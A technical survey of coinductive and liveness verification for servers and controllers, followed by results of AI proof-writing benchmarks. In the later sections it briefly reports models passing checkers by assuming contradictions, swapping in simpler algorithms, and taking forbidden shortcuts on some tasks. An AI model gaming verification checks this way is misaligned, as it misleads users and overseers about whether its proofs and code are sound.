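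The counting server has two kinds of state. In wait(n), it has sent n replies and is waiting for a request. When one arrives, it moves to send(n + 1), where it sends the number n + 1 and moves to wait(n + 1). To show that wait(0) is in Live, let X be the set of all states wait(n).

- By rule 1, send(n + 1) is in Soon(X), because it sends a reply and leads to wait(n + 1), which is in X.
- By rule 2, wait(n) is in Soon(X), because it leads only to send(n + 1).

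So X ⊆ Soon(X), and by coinduction every wait(n) is in Live. The proof assumes another request always arrives. If the clients stop sending requests, the server correctly waits forever.

A silent loop fails because its only step leads back to itself. Rule 2 would put it in Soon(X) only if it were already there, so the least set does not contain it.

Correnson and colleagues prove a similar property of a program that repeatedly gets a number n, counts down to 0 and prints "done". The outer part of their proof is coinductive and needs only the state at the top of the loop. The inner part is ordinary induction on n. If n is 0, the program prints "done" and returns to the top. Otherwise one step reduces n by one, and the induction hypothesis covers the rest. The same argument shows that the slow server is in Live, since "eventually" allows a delay of any finite length.

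With two clients, the requirement becomes two properties. In the first, only replies to A count, and in the second, only replies to B. The biased server fails the second. As long as A always has a request waiting, every step leads to another state without a reply to B, so rule 1 never applies.

### Fairness by type checking

In 2014, Cave, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Fair Reactive Programming*, put such requirements into types, so that a program's type guarantees its fairness. They start from linear temporal logic, a logic of statements about time. Write ○A for an A available at the next step. "Eventually an A" is then the least solution of

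Event = A + ○Event,

which is an A now or the same promise one step later. As with the delay monad, the least solution lets a program postpone the A only finitely often, while the greatest would also let it postpone for ever.

Their type for a fair scheduler, which chooses between the requests of clients A and B, describes rounds. A round consists of

1. any finite number of As, possibly none
2. at least one B, but finitely many
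3. one A.

Each round is data, so it must end, and then the next round begins. The rounds continue forever because their sequence is codata, so every program of this type serves both clients infinitely often.

Cave and colleagues write two such schedulers. One alternates between A and B. The other serves more and more As before each B, giving B, A, A, B, A, A, A, B and so on. It is fair, although B's waiting time grows without limit. Both schedulers pass the type checker and a check that the inner countdown ends, so neither needs a separate proof of fairness.

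Both clients of the alternating scheduler present a request at every step, and the scheduler serves one and discards the other. Keeping the discarded requests would mean carrying streams into the future, which Cave and colleagues note would cause a space leak. They suggest that a client could resend or change its request after seeing that the scheduler had served the other client.

The guarantee depends on the environment, since a program that promises an output event after an input event must produce the output only if the input eventually arrives. Cave and colleagues also distinguish their guarantee from that of Jeffrey's *Functional Reactive Programming with Liveness Guarantees* (2013), whose types ensure that every input event generates an output event. They argue that if the output must come immediately, this isn't a liveness property in the usual sense, because a single unanswered input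 would violate it.

Cave and colleagues had to give up Nakano's fix, the recursion rule behind guarded recursion, because it would let a program define never = Later(never). This definition postpones an event for ever but still has the type "eventually an A". Programmers have to use more basic forms of recursion instead, and Cave and colleagues translated their own examples into these by hand.

Bahr, Graulund and Møgelberg (2020), in *Diamonds are not forever*, restored fix by using two kinds of next step. The type ▷A works with fix, as before, while "eventually" uses ○A. A program can turn a ○A into a ▷A, but in general not the reverse. The checker therefore rejects the definition of never, because fix gives the self-reference the type ▷Event and Later needs a ○Event.

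The two types differ only over complete runs. After any finite number of steps, an event that a program postpones forever looks the same as one that is merely late. Bahr and colleagues therefore add a level to their mathematical model, after all the finite ones. At that level, ▷Event contains everything that looks right after each finite number of steps, including an event that never arrives, while ○Event contains only events that arrive. The resulting language, Lively RaTT, guarantees productivity and causality, ensures fairness for programs with a fair type, and prevents accidental memory leaks.

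### Almost fair simulations

Types help when the author writes a program in such a language from the start. One can instead compare an existing program with a specification. A simulation is a relation under which the specification can match every step of the program. Simulations work well for safety properties but fail for liveness, because a specification can match the steps of a program that runs forever by also never finishing.

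Correnson and colleagues write specifications as Büchi automata, which have marked states. A run is valid only if it visits marked states infinitely often. To require infinitely many "done" messages, one marks the state that the specification reaches after each "done". The program can also have marked states, which express assumptions about its environment, for example that the scheduler keeps giving it time.

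For a program without such assumptions, they give a simple version of simulation and use it for the countdown program. It is defined as a least fixed point inside a greatest one, and the proof may close a loop only after the specification has visited a marked state.

Assumptions make the comparison harder. For example, a program might wait until a scheduler starts it, work for an unknown number of steps, report "done" and wait again. The assumptions are that the scheduler always starts it again and that the work always ends. An existing method, delay simulation, can't prove that "done" occurs infinitely often. It requires a proof that "done" will follow whenever the program reaches its marked state, at the start of the work, but that proof can't use the assumption that the work ends.

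Repeated delay simulation, a new relation, lets the person writing the proof ignore finitely many marked states of the program each time the specification reaches one of its own. An obligation in the proof can then begin while the program is already working. The assumption excludes runs in which that work never ends, because the program would never visit its marked state again.

Small changes to these definitions can make them unsound. Correnson and colleagues show that a natural simplification, merging the two nested relations into one, allows a proof that a program satisfies a specification that no run can satisfy. They checked in Rocq that their own versions are sound. No method based on simulation can prove every true claim of this kind. With their methods, the user chooses the proof steps and Rocq checks them.

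### Automatic checks and proofs

The effort a guarantee requires depends on how much the language restricts its programs.

| Guarantee | What an automatic check can establish | When somebody has to write a proof |
|---|---|---|
| A reply before a deadline | A synchronous compiler and a timing analysis together establish it | For programs with unbounded loops or recursion |
| Memory fixed in advance | A synchronous compiler establishes it | For programs that create data or clients as they run |
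| No accidental storage of old inputs | Type checkers like Krishnaswami's and Rizzo's establish it | To limit storage that the programmer intends |
| Every client eventually gets a reply | The type checker establishes it for programs written with a fair type | For other programs with infinitely many states |
| The right replies | An algorithm can compare a finite-state program with a specification | For most programs with infinitely many states |

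Programs with finitely many states are a special case because an algorithm can in principle explore every state. They include synchronous programs whose inputs have finitely many possible values, so even fairness and correct replies are decidable for these programs. But one 32-bit counter has about 4 billion possible values, and two have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, too many to visit one by one.

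The check, automatic or not, needs a precise statement of which replies are correct. The constant server is prompt, uses almost no memory and can serve any number of clients fairly. It is wrong only because its users want a count, and a checker can reject it only if somebody has written down that requirement, for example as the equations for count(n).

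## Terminating steps inside an outer loop

Many verified servers and controllers use no codata. Their programmers write a terminating step function that takes the current state and one event and returns the next state and an action. A short loop, written in a language that isn't total, waits for an event, applies the step function, performs the action and repeats with the new state. The checker then deals only with an ordinary terminating function, and the loop is short enough for people to check by reading.

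### The counting server as a step function

For the counting server, the state is the number n of requests so far, and the event is a request r:

step(n, r) = (n + 1, Reply(n + 1)).

The loop starts in state 0. When the first request arrives, it computes step(0, r), stores the 1 and sends the reply 1. Any termination checker accepts step, because it contains no recursion. The altered server fails the check, because step(3, r) would contain the search that can never succeed.

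Since Server is a final coalgebra, each state of a step function determines exactly one member of Server, which unfolds the step function one request at a time. From state n, this server replies n + 1 and continues from state n + 1. These are the two equations that define count, so the server is count(n). Conversely, any member of Server gives a step function whose state is the server itself. The two styles can therefore express the same behaviours.

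In the codata version, the repetition is part of the program, because count(n) refers to count(n + 1). In the other version, it is in the outer loop, so a theorem about step covers only one event. To prove something about a whole run, one has to model the run as a sequence of states, each obtained from the previous one by step. Safety properties then need only ordinary induction on the number of events. Liveness properties also need the assumption that the loop keeps going.

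The codata version also needs a trusted loop, because some runtime has to keep requesting the next reply. The counting server would reply 1 forever if the outer loop never stored the new state, or if the codata runtime kept using count(0) instead of its continuation.

The styles differ more in how easily programs combine. The wrapper plusOne is simple to write for step functions, because it only changes the action. But the counting server that wraps itself has no direct counterpart as a step function, since its state would have to gain a wrapper with each request. The programmer has to notice that a number can represent the wrappers. A step function that asks for a name and then a password also has to store which answer it is waiting for, whereas an interaction tree records this by position.

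Step functions are also harder to mix because their state types can differ. The counting server and the log server both have the type Server, so a program can keep them in one list. Written as step functions, they have different state types, a number and a log, so a program that mixes them needs a new type that covers both.

### Verified distributed systems

Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues used this architecture for two distributed systems in *IronFleet* (2015). IronRSL keeps copies of a service on several machines in agreement, so the service survives if some of them fail. IronKV is a key-value store that spreads its keys over several machines and can move busy keys to dedicated machines. Each machine runs a short main loop, which users have to trust, around code that the team verified in Dafny, a language designed for verification.

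The proofs connect three descriptions of each system. From top to bottom, these are a short specification that treats the whole system as a single state machine, a description of the machines and the messages between them, and the code. *IronFleet* gives the toy example of a lock that one machine holds at a time. Its specification is only a list of machines whose n-th entry held the lock in period n, and a step adds any valid machine to the list. In the middle description, the holder sends a transfer message, and the machine that accepts it announces that it now has the lock. The proof matches each step of a lower description to zero, one or several steps of the one above.

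In the middle description, each machine reads messages, updates its state and sends messages in one indivisible step. Real machines do these things gradually, and they run at the same time. Hawblitzel and colleagues therefore require the code to have a property that allows its operations to be reordered into indivisible steps. Dafny checks for this property, but a small part of the argument that the reordering is valid exists only on paper.

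They proved that both systems follow their specifications down to the bytes of each network packet, even if the network loses, duplicates or reorders packets. They also gave liveness proofs, which the C server described earlier lacked. In IronRSL, a client that keeps sending a request eventually gets a reply, assuming that enough machines run their loops at some minimum frequency without running out of memory, and that the network between them eventually delivers messages on time. In IronKV, the reliable-transmission component eventually delivers each message, provided that every machine's loop runs infinitely often and that the network eventually delivers any message that a machine keeps resending.

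Dafny uses an automatic solver to fill in many small proof steps, but Hawblitzel and colleagues write that the tools still needed considerable help from the developer. To make liveness proofs easier, they wrote a verified library of 40 basic rules of temporal logic and designed the protocols around actions that a machine can perform at any moment. They verified only new code written for the purpose, and its performance was competitive with that of unverified systems.

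### Controllers that eventually settle

Kubernetes manages clusters of computers using programs called controllers. A user describes the desired state of the cluster, such as three running copies of a database, and a controller repeatedly compares the cluster with the description and corrects any difference.

*Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can fail. A controller for ZooKeeper, a coordination service, has to create a network service, then a configuration, then the copies of the program. If it crashes after creating the service, it finds the service when it restarts and skips the configuration too, because it assumes that both were created together. The configuration never appears, however often the controller runs.

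Anvil is a framework for writing controllers in Rust and proving that they don't get stuck like this. The developer writes a function

step(d, r, s) = (s′, q),

where d is the desired state, r is the response to the previous request, s is the controller's own state and q is the next request to Kubernetes. The states are labels such as "check the service" and "create or update the configuration". A loop applies step until the controller is done or reports an error, and a Kubernetes library, which users have to trust, starts the whole procedure again when something changes. Each step makes at most one request, so the proofs can treat it as a single change to the cluster.

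The main property that Sun and colleagues prove is called eventually stable reconciliation. In temporal logic, □P means that P holds now and at every later moment, and ◇P means that P holds now or at some later moment. The property is

for every d, □(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d)),

where desire(d) means that d is currently the desired state and match(d) means that the cluster matches d. The formula is easiest to read from the inside.

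- ◇□match(d) means that the cluster eventually matches d and never stops matching it.
- □desire(d) is the condition for this. If users keep changing the description, the controller may never catch up.
- The outer □ requires the rest to hold at every moment, whatever has happened before.

A controller that reaches the desired state and later damages it violates the property. This property allows only finitely many mismatches, whereas the earlier property Live required infinitely many replies.

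Strictly speaking, the formula requires only one success, after the description has changed for the last time. But a controller can't determine which change is the last, so Sun and colleagues expect it to succeed whenever a description stays the same for long enough. The formula sets no limit on how long that is, so an extremely slow controller could satisfy it.

Anvil assumes that any number of crashes and network failures can happen, but that they eventually stop. If a controller could keep crashing forever, no proof would be possible, and a proof that allowed only one crash would be of little use. The proof has two parts. The first shows that the controller makes progress from any state once its surroundings are stable, and the second shows that they do become stable.

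Sun and colleagues verified controllers for ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and FluentBit, with features and performance comparable to widely used unverified controllers. The proofs were 4.5 to 7.4 times as long as the code, and writing them exposed deep bugs in early versions and in the unverified controllers that served as models. For RabbitMQ they also proved a safety property, that the controller never changes the number of copies in an unsafe way. In an analysis of bugs that testing tools had found in 16 popular controllers, 70 bugs (69%) kept a controller from ever reaching the desired state.

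### Programs inside the Linux kernel

Linux uses the same division of labour without requiring programmers to write proofs. Users can load small programs called eBPF programs into the kernel and attach them to events such as the arrival of a network packet. The kernel runs the program once for each event and acts on its result, for example by dropping the packet. The program stores any values it needs for later events in tables that the kernel keeps. The program is therefore a step function, the tables hold its state, and the kernel supplies the loop.

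An eBPF program that never returned could freeze the computer, so a part of the kernel called the verifier examines each program before the kernel accepts it. The verifier follows the program's possible paths, tracks the values it may be handling, and rejects the program if it might access forbidden memory. It also rejects the program if it has examined a million instructions without finishing. Until 2019 the verifier rejected nearly all loops, but it now accepts a loop that it can follow to the end.

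The altered counting server would fail, because the verifier would follow the search until it reached its limit. A server whose loop counts down from a billion before each reply would fail for the same reason. The verifier rejects slow programs that a productivity check accepts, but it also rejects long computations that somebody may need. It doesn't check whether the replies are right, so the constant server, which always replies 7, would pass. Users also have to trust the verifier, a large C program in which researchers have repeatedly found bugs that let harmful programs through.

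### Endless loops in Lean

Programmers can write the step function, the proofs and the loop all in Lean. But according to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's type theory doesn't support codata types directly, so the loop needs special treatment.

The simplest treatment is the keyword `partial`, which makes a function opaque to Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. The kernel requires only that the result type have at least one member, so no one can use a partial function to prove a false statement. A programmer can prove theorems about `step` and call it from a partial loop, but can prove almost nothing about the loop itself.

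The keyword `partial_fixpoint` allows more. It also removes the need for a termination proof, but users can rely on the function's defining equation in proofs. The reference manual's example looks for the first number from i onwards that has some property p:

find(p, i) = i if p(i) holds, and find(p, i + 1) otherwise.

If no such number exists, the equation requires only that all the results be equal. A function that always returns 42 satisfies it. In Lean's logic, `find` is some function that satisfies the equation.

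Lean has to make sure that at least one such function exists. No function that returns numbers satisfies the equation f(x) = f(x) + 1, for instance. Lean therefore accepts the definition if every recursive call is a tail call, meaning that the function returns the call's result unchanged. A constant function then always satisfies the recursive cases, as it does for find.

Lean also accepts certain functions with other kinds of recursive call if their results have a type such as Option. A member of Option(Number) is either some(m), for a number m, or none. Lean constructs the function from approximations. The first returns none for every input, and each later one runs the function's body with the previous approximation in place of the recursive calls. If every approximation returns none for some input, so does the function. Lean provides a rule for proving that any number the function returns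 has a given property.

The search for a number that is both even and odd shows what each method allows.

| How the programmer writes search | What Lean requires | What a user can prove about search(0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recursion | A termination proof, which doesn't exist | Nothing, because Lean rejects the definition |
| `partial` | A result type with a member | Only that it is a number |
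| `partial_fixpoint`, returning a number | Also that all recursive calls are tail calls | That it equals search(1), search(2) and so on |
| `partial_fixpoint`, returning an Option | Recursive calls in permitted positions | That it equals none |

The last row means that a theorem proved in Lean can fail to hold for the compiled program. Suppose the altered counting server runs search(0) on its fourth request and sends the number it finds, or 4 if the result is none. In Lean's logic, search(0) is none, so the altered step function always gives the same reply as the original. A user can prove the two functions equal, and every theorem about the counting server then holds for the altered one. But the compiled program runs the search, which never ends, so it never sends the fourth reply.

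The theorem is true because it concerns a mathematical function that has a value for every input, but it doesn't show that the compiled program ever produces that value. Anyone who relies on Lean to ensure that each step finishes must therefore check that neither the step function nor anything it calls uses `partial`, `partial_fixpoint` or `unsafe`. Lean places even fewer restrictions on `unsafe` definitions than on the other two.

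### Iterators marked finite or productive

Lean's standard library contains step functions of its own, called iterators. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Iterator Definitions*, an iterator consists of a state and a step function with three possible results:

- yield: here is a value and the next state
- skip: here is the next state, but no value yet
- done: there are no more values.

A skip plays the role of a silent step, so a programmer can define a filter first and prove facts about it separately.

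Lean classifies iterators by what somebody has proved about them. A finite iterator finishes after finitely many steps. A productive one takes only finitely many steps before it yields a value or finishes, but may yield values forever. An iterator with neither proof may still be finite or productive. The iterator that yields 0, 1, 2 and so on is easy to prove productive, because every step yields a value. A filter that kept only numbers that are both even and odd would run forever without yielding one, so nobody could prove it productive.

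These labels help in writing functions that must terminate. For example, a function that returns the first value of an iterator has to call itself after each skip. Lean accepts this recursion for productive iterators, even infinite ones, because the number of remaining skips shrinks with each call.

But most library functions that consume iterators don't require either proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Consuming Iterators* defines a list of all natural numbers by converting the iterator above into a list. Lean accepts the definition, which loops forever when run, even though the programmer never wrote `partial`. If the programmer first applies `ensureTermination` to the iterator, Lean requires a proof that it is finite and rejects the definition.

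Iterators also show how quickly state types grow. The iterator that outputs the length of each string in a list has a type that refers to the list's iterator, the length function, and several other details. The reference manual advises programmers to let Lean work out the type instead of writing it themselves.

### Coinductive predicates

Since version 4.25, released on 14 November 2025, Lean programmers can use the keyword `coinductive` to define predicates, which yield true or false statements (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.25.0*, 2025). In the release notes' example, an infinite sequence of steps starts at a if some step leads from a to a state b and an infinite sequence starts at b. If this were an ordinary inductive definition, the predicate would be false for every a, because the definition has no base case.

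Różowski (2025), in *Core support for coinductive predicates*, explains how Lean handles such definitions:

1. Lean replaces the self-reference by an arbitrary predicate P, which leaves a description of a single step.
2. It checks that the description is monotone, meaning that if P holds in more cases, the description does too.
3. It takes the greatest solution and generates a coinduction principle for it.

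The second step rejects definitions that refer to themselves under a negation. For example, one might define P, the property of having no infinite chain, to hold for a state if P holds for none of its successors. Lean rejects this definition because if P held for more states, the defining condition would hold for fewer.

Coinductive predicates are enough to compare step functions, because the two conditions for a bisimulation can define a predicate on pairs of states. To prove that the initial states of the counting server and the log server behave alike, a user supplies the relation n = length(l) from the earlier proof and checks one step. The proof doesn't need the type Server, but its conclusion is weaker than saying that the two servers are equal.

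Różowski says this is why the developers stopped at predicates. People can often work with bisimulations directly, and the encoding is simple and leaves Lean's kernel unchanged. He expects no trouble of the kind Rocq had with constructors. If Lean ever added codata to its kernel, he thinks defining it by observations would be the most reasonable choice.

Predicates can also express liveness. For instance, a user can define Soon(X), from the previous section, as an ordinary inductive predicate and then define Live as the greatest predicate X that implies Soon(X). The user may have to prove that Soon is monotone, because Lean's automatic test recognises only certain forms.

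### Codata from libraries

Lean users who want actual streams or servers have to get them from a library. One such library is QPFTypes, which Keizer (2023) describes in *Implementing a definitional (co)datatype package in Lean 4*. It adds a `codata` command that translates a description of a type into constructions Lean already has, so a fault in the library can't make Lean inconsistent. Programmers can use it to define infinite lists and trees, including types that mix data with codata.

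Defining members of these types is harder. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, *A (co)datatype package for Lean 4, based on Quotients of Polynomial Functors* only lets users define corecursive functions through a low-level principle that takes a step function and a starting state. For the counting server, the step function is the one from the start of this section. Every definition made this way is productive, because Lean has already checked that the step function terminates. The package doesn't support types that refer to each other, and its page describes it as a proof of concept that is "not at all ready for serious use".

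A newer library, from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria in March 2026, lets users write more natural definitions, as ordinary recursive equations marked `partial_fixpoint`. The map function on streams then looks as it would in any functional language. Reservoir's *Coinductive* explains that the library represents an infinite object as a sequence of finite approximations that agree with one another, much like the model of guarded recursion. The library also includes interaction trees with a loop that takes no silent step before repeating.

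Lean doesn't check that these definitions are productive. The page's example of potentially infinite streams starts its approximations from the empty stream, so a stream defined only as equal to itself is empty instead of illegal. As with Nowak and Rusu's trees, the author of a server still has to prove that it isn't stuck. The library is in early development and, according to its page, is incomplete and may change.

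### The September 2026 release

Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September 2026, extends an experimental notation for loop invariants to iterators, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). The programmer writes the invariant beside the loop, in terms of the elements already processed and those remaining. Both are lists, which are finite in Lean, so the notation doesn't fit a loop that never ends. The release highlights mention no codata types.

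The release also fixes three faults that made it possible to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found them with the company's internal AI models. One was in the kernel's cache of earlier comparisons, which could affect the results of later ones. Another let a program extract data from something that should have counted only as a proof. The third was an overflowing counter in Lean's memory management, which an attacker could exploit on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

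All three faults required deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. The independent checker nanoda caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the first fault, but it accepted the false proof based on the second.

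## What AI systems can write and prove about long-running programs

To get the counting server past a strict gatekeeper, an author has to write the program, specify what it should do (for instance with the two equations for count(n)), and prove that it does. An AI system may be good at one of these and bad at another. Most published tests give the model a finished specification, so they don't measure whether it can write one. Most also concern functions that return a result and stop.

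### Verified functions

Vericoding means having a language model write code together with a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal specification. The largest test of this ability, *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), contains 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. If the checker rejects the program or proof, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in all.

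The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. These rates aren't a fair comparison of the languages, because the tasks differ. For example, more than half of the Lean tasks come from a collection that exists only in Lean.

The tasks come mainly from programming puzzles, earlier verification exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries. Most require a single function. Some require several that work together, such as heap insertion and removal, with a proof that removing every element gives a sorted list. None of the sources is a collection of servers or controllers.

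A specification that consists of a function's type and conditions on its inputs and results is poorly suited to programs that run forever. Conditions on results describe what is true when the function returns. A server's main loop never returns, so it satisfies them whatever it does. The format does suit a step function, which returns after each event.

In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the many easy tasks in the earlier benchmark inflated its success rates. They chose 77 textbook algorithms and had experts write equivalent specifications for each in all three languages. The algorithms compute an answer and stop, and they cover data structures, sorting, graphs, dynamic programming and mathematics. With eight rounds of corrections, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43% in Dafny and 12% in each of Verus and Lean. With fifteen rounds, Gemini-3 Flash solved 40% in Dafny, 25% in Verus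 and 8% in Lean.

These figures count a solution only if a second language model judged that it used the requested algorithm. Without that condition, GPT-5.3 Codex's result in Lean would double to 23%. Some of the excluded solutions passed the checker by assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Others correctly implemented a simpler algorithm. One task asks for union-find, a data structure that records which items belong to the same group, with path compression, which speeds up later lookups. A version without path compression gives the same answers, so it meets the specification, just as the slow server meets the specification of count(0).

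### Machines that react forever

Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, tested models on finite-state machines that never stop, reading inputs and setting outputs at every step. The specifications are formulas of linear temporal logic, which can state, for example, that every request eventually gets a reply. The researchers took 433 specifications, all known to be achievable, from a 2025 competition for synthesis tools, which construct such machines automatically.

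GPT-5 had one attempt at each specification, with no feedback, in each of two formats, SMV (the input language of a model checker) and AIGER (which describes a circuit of logic gates). The model checker then tested each machine against its specification, so GPT-5 didn't have to write any proofs.

| Outcome for GPT-5 | SMV | AIGER |
|---|---|---|
| Correct machine | 229 | 150 |
| Syntax error | 51 | 145 |
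| Machine violates the specification | 40 | 48 |
| Model used up its output limit | 72 | 90 |
| Model checker ran out of time | 41 | 0 |

GPT-5 solved 53% of the tasks in SMV format and 35% in AIGER. Syntax errors caused most of the difference between the formats. Qwen, an open model that could keep trying for ten minutes without feedback, solved 50 tasks in SMV and 4 in AIGER.

A conventional synthesis tool, ltlsynt, did much better, producing machines for 396 specifications and taking 4.6 seconds on average. The model checker confirmed 354 of them and ran out of time on the other 42. Egolf and colleagues count all 396 as solutions when they compare speed, because the tool's method guarantees correct machines. ltlsynt solved 143 tasks that neither language model solved, and GPT-5 solved five that nothing else did.

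The comparison probably understates what language models can do, since GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and never received the model checker's feedback. But the machines are simpler than most servers. Their variables are only true or false, so a synthesis tool can build the whole machine from the formula. No such tool exists for arbitrary programs with unbounded counters and queues.

Egolf and colleagues also had to rule out SMV programs that can reach a state with no next step. The model checker tests formulas only on infinite runs. A program that always gets stuck has no infinite runs, so it satisfies every formula, and checking the formulas alone would let a frozen controller pass. They therefore used an option that requires every state to have a next step.

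### Proofs about controllers

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test to verifying servers and controllers. It uses 849 functions and lemmas from eight existing projects verified with Verus, including Anvil, a framework for Kubernetes controllers, and a Verus version of the key-value store IronKV. The proof of each function or lemma was deleted, and the model had to write a new one from the code and specification. The model worked as a coding agent, with no limit on how often it could run Verus.

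People usually divide a long proof into lemmas. In the normal tasks, the model can use the lemmas that the human proof relied on and doesn't have to prove them. For 460 tasks there is also a harder version without those lemmas. The table gives the results for three models from 2025.

| Source of the tasks | Normal tasks | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5, lemmas removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
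| Anvil's temporal-logic library | 104 | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% of 83 |
| Anvil's controller | 63 | 16% | 37% | 83% | 41% of 58 |
| IronKV | 118 | 62% | 84% | 96% | 97% of 30 |
| Atmosphere, an operating system | 157 | 43% | 83% | 93% | 96% of 71 |
| All eight projects | 849 | 50% | 81% | 94% | 87% of 460 |

Anvil's liveness proofs involve both its library and its controllers, which differ greatly in difficulty. The library contains general rules of temporal logic, and its tasks average 84 lines. A controller task has about 4,000 lines, half of them specification, because the proof concerns a state machine for the whole cluster. Yang and colleagues don't report liveness lemmas separately, so the 83% also includes safety lemmas.

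Opus 4.5 succeeded on 83% of individual tasks, but that rate doesn't apply to whole controllers, because a controller's proof is complete only when every lemma in it is proved. In the normal tasks, the human authors had also already chosen the lemmas. Without that help, the model proved 24 of 58 controller tasks, averaging $96 and 46 minutes each. On one controller task, it used more than $500 and stopped without a proof.

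Yang and colleagues attribute the failures on the controller to inductive invariants. To see the difficulty, suppose the counting server stores its count n in a variable that could also hold negative numbers, and we want to prove that it never replies 0. It replies n + 1, so n must never be −1. Induction on the number of requests fails if we assume only that n is not −1, because n could be −2, and the next request would make it −1. The proof works with the stronger claim that n is never negative, which is true at the start, remains true after each request, and rules out −1.

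For the counting server the stronger claim is obvious, but for a controller it may involve every message in transit and every possible crash. Yang and colleagues think that models may find it counterintuitive to prove more than they need. Finding the relation for a proof by coinduction also requires choosing a stronger claim, so the controller results are the best available, though indirect, evidence of how models would do on coinductive proofs.

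The model might have memorised Anvil's proofs, since the code was public before the model was trained. Atmosphere's code was not public when Yang and colleagues received it in late November 2025, and Opus 4.5 did about as well on it as on the whole benchmark. They also compared Sonnet 4.5's proofs with the human ones, and a typical proof shared only 6.5% of its added lines with the human version.

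The models needed feedback from the verifier. Sonnet 4.5 got the proof right with a single run of Verus on only 3% of the tasks it solved. Without a tool that detects forbidden changes, Sonnet 4 took illegitimate shortcuts on 14% of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. When the models could run this tool themselves, each model's rate fell below 1.5%.

The success rate on the controller rose from 16% with GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 83% with Opus 4.5, released that November. Stronger models have appeared since, so the failures reported in this benchmark may already be out of date.

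### No experiment on coinductive proofs

Searches of preprints on coinduction, interaction trees, Lustre and Scade found no experiment in which an AI system wrote a proof by coinduction, a proof about interaction trees or a verified Lustre program. Such experiments may exist elsewhere, but nobody seems to have published a success rate.

The nearest result is a Rocq proof about a compiler. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 proved that one pass of CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Rocq programs, preserves the meaning of programs. Paraskevopoulou guided the model but wrote none of the proof herself. The proof was about 7,800 lines long and took about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months to prove a similar pass correct, in 5,300 lines.

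The model had that earlier proof as a template, and adapting a technique is easier than inventing one. Still, the result shows that a model can carry out a long proof in Rocq, the system in which Xia and colleagues built interaction trees. The model has not been tested on handling guardedness errors or finding a bisimulation for a new server.

Researchers don't necessarily use AI for coinductive proofs. *Barbed Similarity for the π-Calculus in Beluga* (2026), a machine-checked study of when concurrent processes behave alike, states that the formalisation and proofs are entirely the authors' own work and that AI tools only helped with the wording.

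One obstacle may be a lack of training data. *Large Language Models for Verification of Reactive Programs* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes using a language model to guide a model checker through programs with too many states to explore, but says that high-quality training data for this isn't available. The project is building its own dataset, and the evaluation is still to come.

### Describing real systems in TLA+

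Most servers in use have no formal specification, so verifying them starts with a mathematical description of what the code does. Engineers often write such descriptions in TLA+, a language for concurrent and distributed systems. A TLA+ model lists the system's variables, their initial values and the steps that can change them. The tool TLC can then explore the model's states to check its properties.

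Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, tested whether AI systems can write such models from source code. They used eleven systems, from a spinlock, a simple lock for threads, to the programs that keep copies of data in agreement in Etcd and Redis. Each result goes through four tests:

1. Is the syntax correct?
2. Can TLC run the model without errors?
3. Does the model allow what the real system does? The researchers record runs of the system and check whether the model permits the same steps. They call this conformance.
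4. Does the model have the safety and liveness properties that the system should have?

The spinlock was easy for models from mid-2025, but etcd was hard. Given etcd's source code and a list of the actions to describe, only one of four models, Claude Sonnet 4, produced a description with correct syntax, and that description conformed to the code on under 8% of the actions.

The descriptions violated 41.9% of the liveness properties and 8.3% of the safety properties. One frequent cause of the liveness violations was a missing or wrong fairness assumption. By default, a system in TLA+ may stand still forever even when a step is possible, so the author has to add the assumption that certain steps eventually happen if they remain possible. Without it, "every thread eventually releases the lock" is false even for a correct lock.

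In 2026 the same team reran the tests with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and reported the results on the blog of SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems research. The leading models were almost perfect on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on properties. Property scores varied widely, with the weakest model at 16% and Gemini 3.1 at 81%.

Many of the errors came from describing a textbook version of the system. In ZooKeeper's leader election, each server keeps only the latest vote from every other server. Claude Sonnet's description kept the old votes too, so it could count two votes from one server, which the real program never does. In the description, servers also refused messages from a later election round, whereas a real server moves to that round and then processes the message. The description therefore left out states that the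 real system passes through in every election.

Any proof about such a description would apply to a different program. The researchers caught these errors only because they compared the description with the running code.

They also report that coding agents do much better than a language model alone, and that Specula, an agent they are developing for this purpose, gets full marks for conformance and properties on all the current tasks. The same team built the agent and the benchmark, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The conformance score also covers only recorded behaviour. In one run, the traces never included one of a lock's operations, so the description of that operation could not be checked against them.

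### Stating the right property

None of these results shows that AI systems can decide what a long-running program ought to do. In SysMoBench, people wrote the properties as templates, and a language model only translated them into the terms of each description. Yang and colleagues left specification writing out of their benchmark, and note that a verifier can't check whether a specification matches what the user wants. Bursuc and colleagues mention two benchmarks, with 161 and 189 Lean tasks, in which models also write specifications, but only for ordinary functions.

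Errors in specifications of ordinary functions are already common enough to matter. Bursuc and colleagues found a few specifications that trivial programs could satisfy, partly because language models had dropped conditions when translating them and partly because the human-written originals were incomplete. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 report of errors in 10% of the specifications in one of the two Lean benchmarks.

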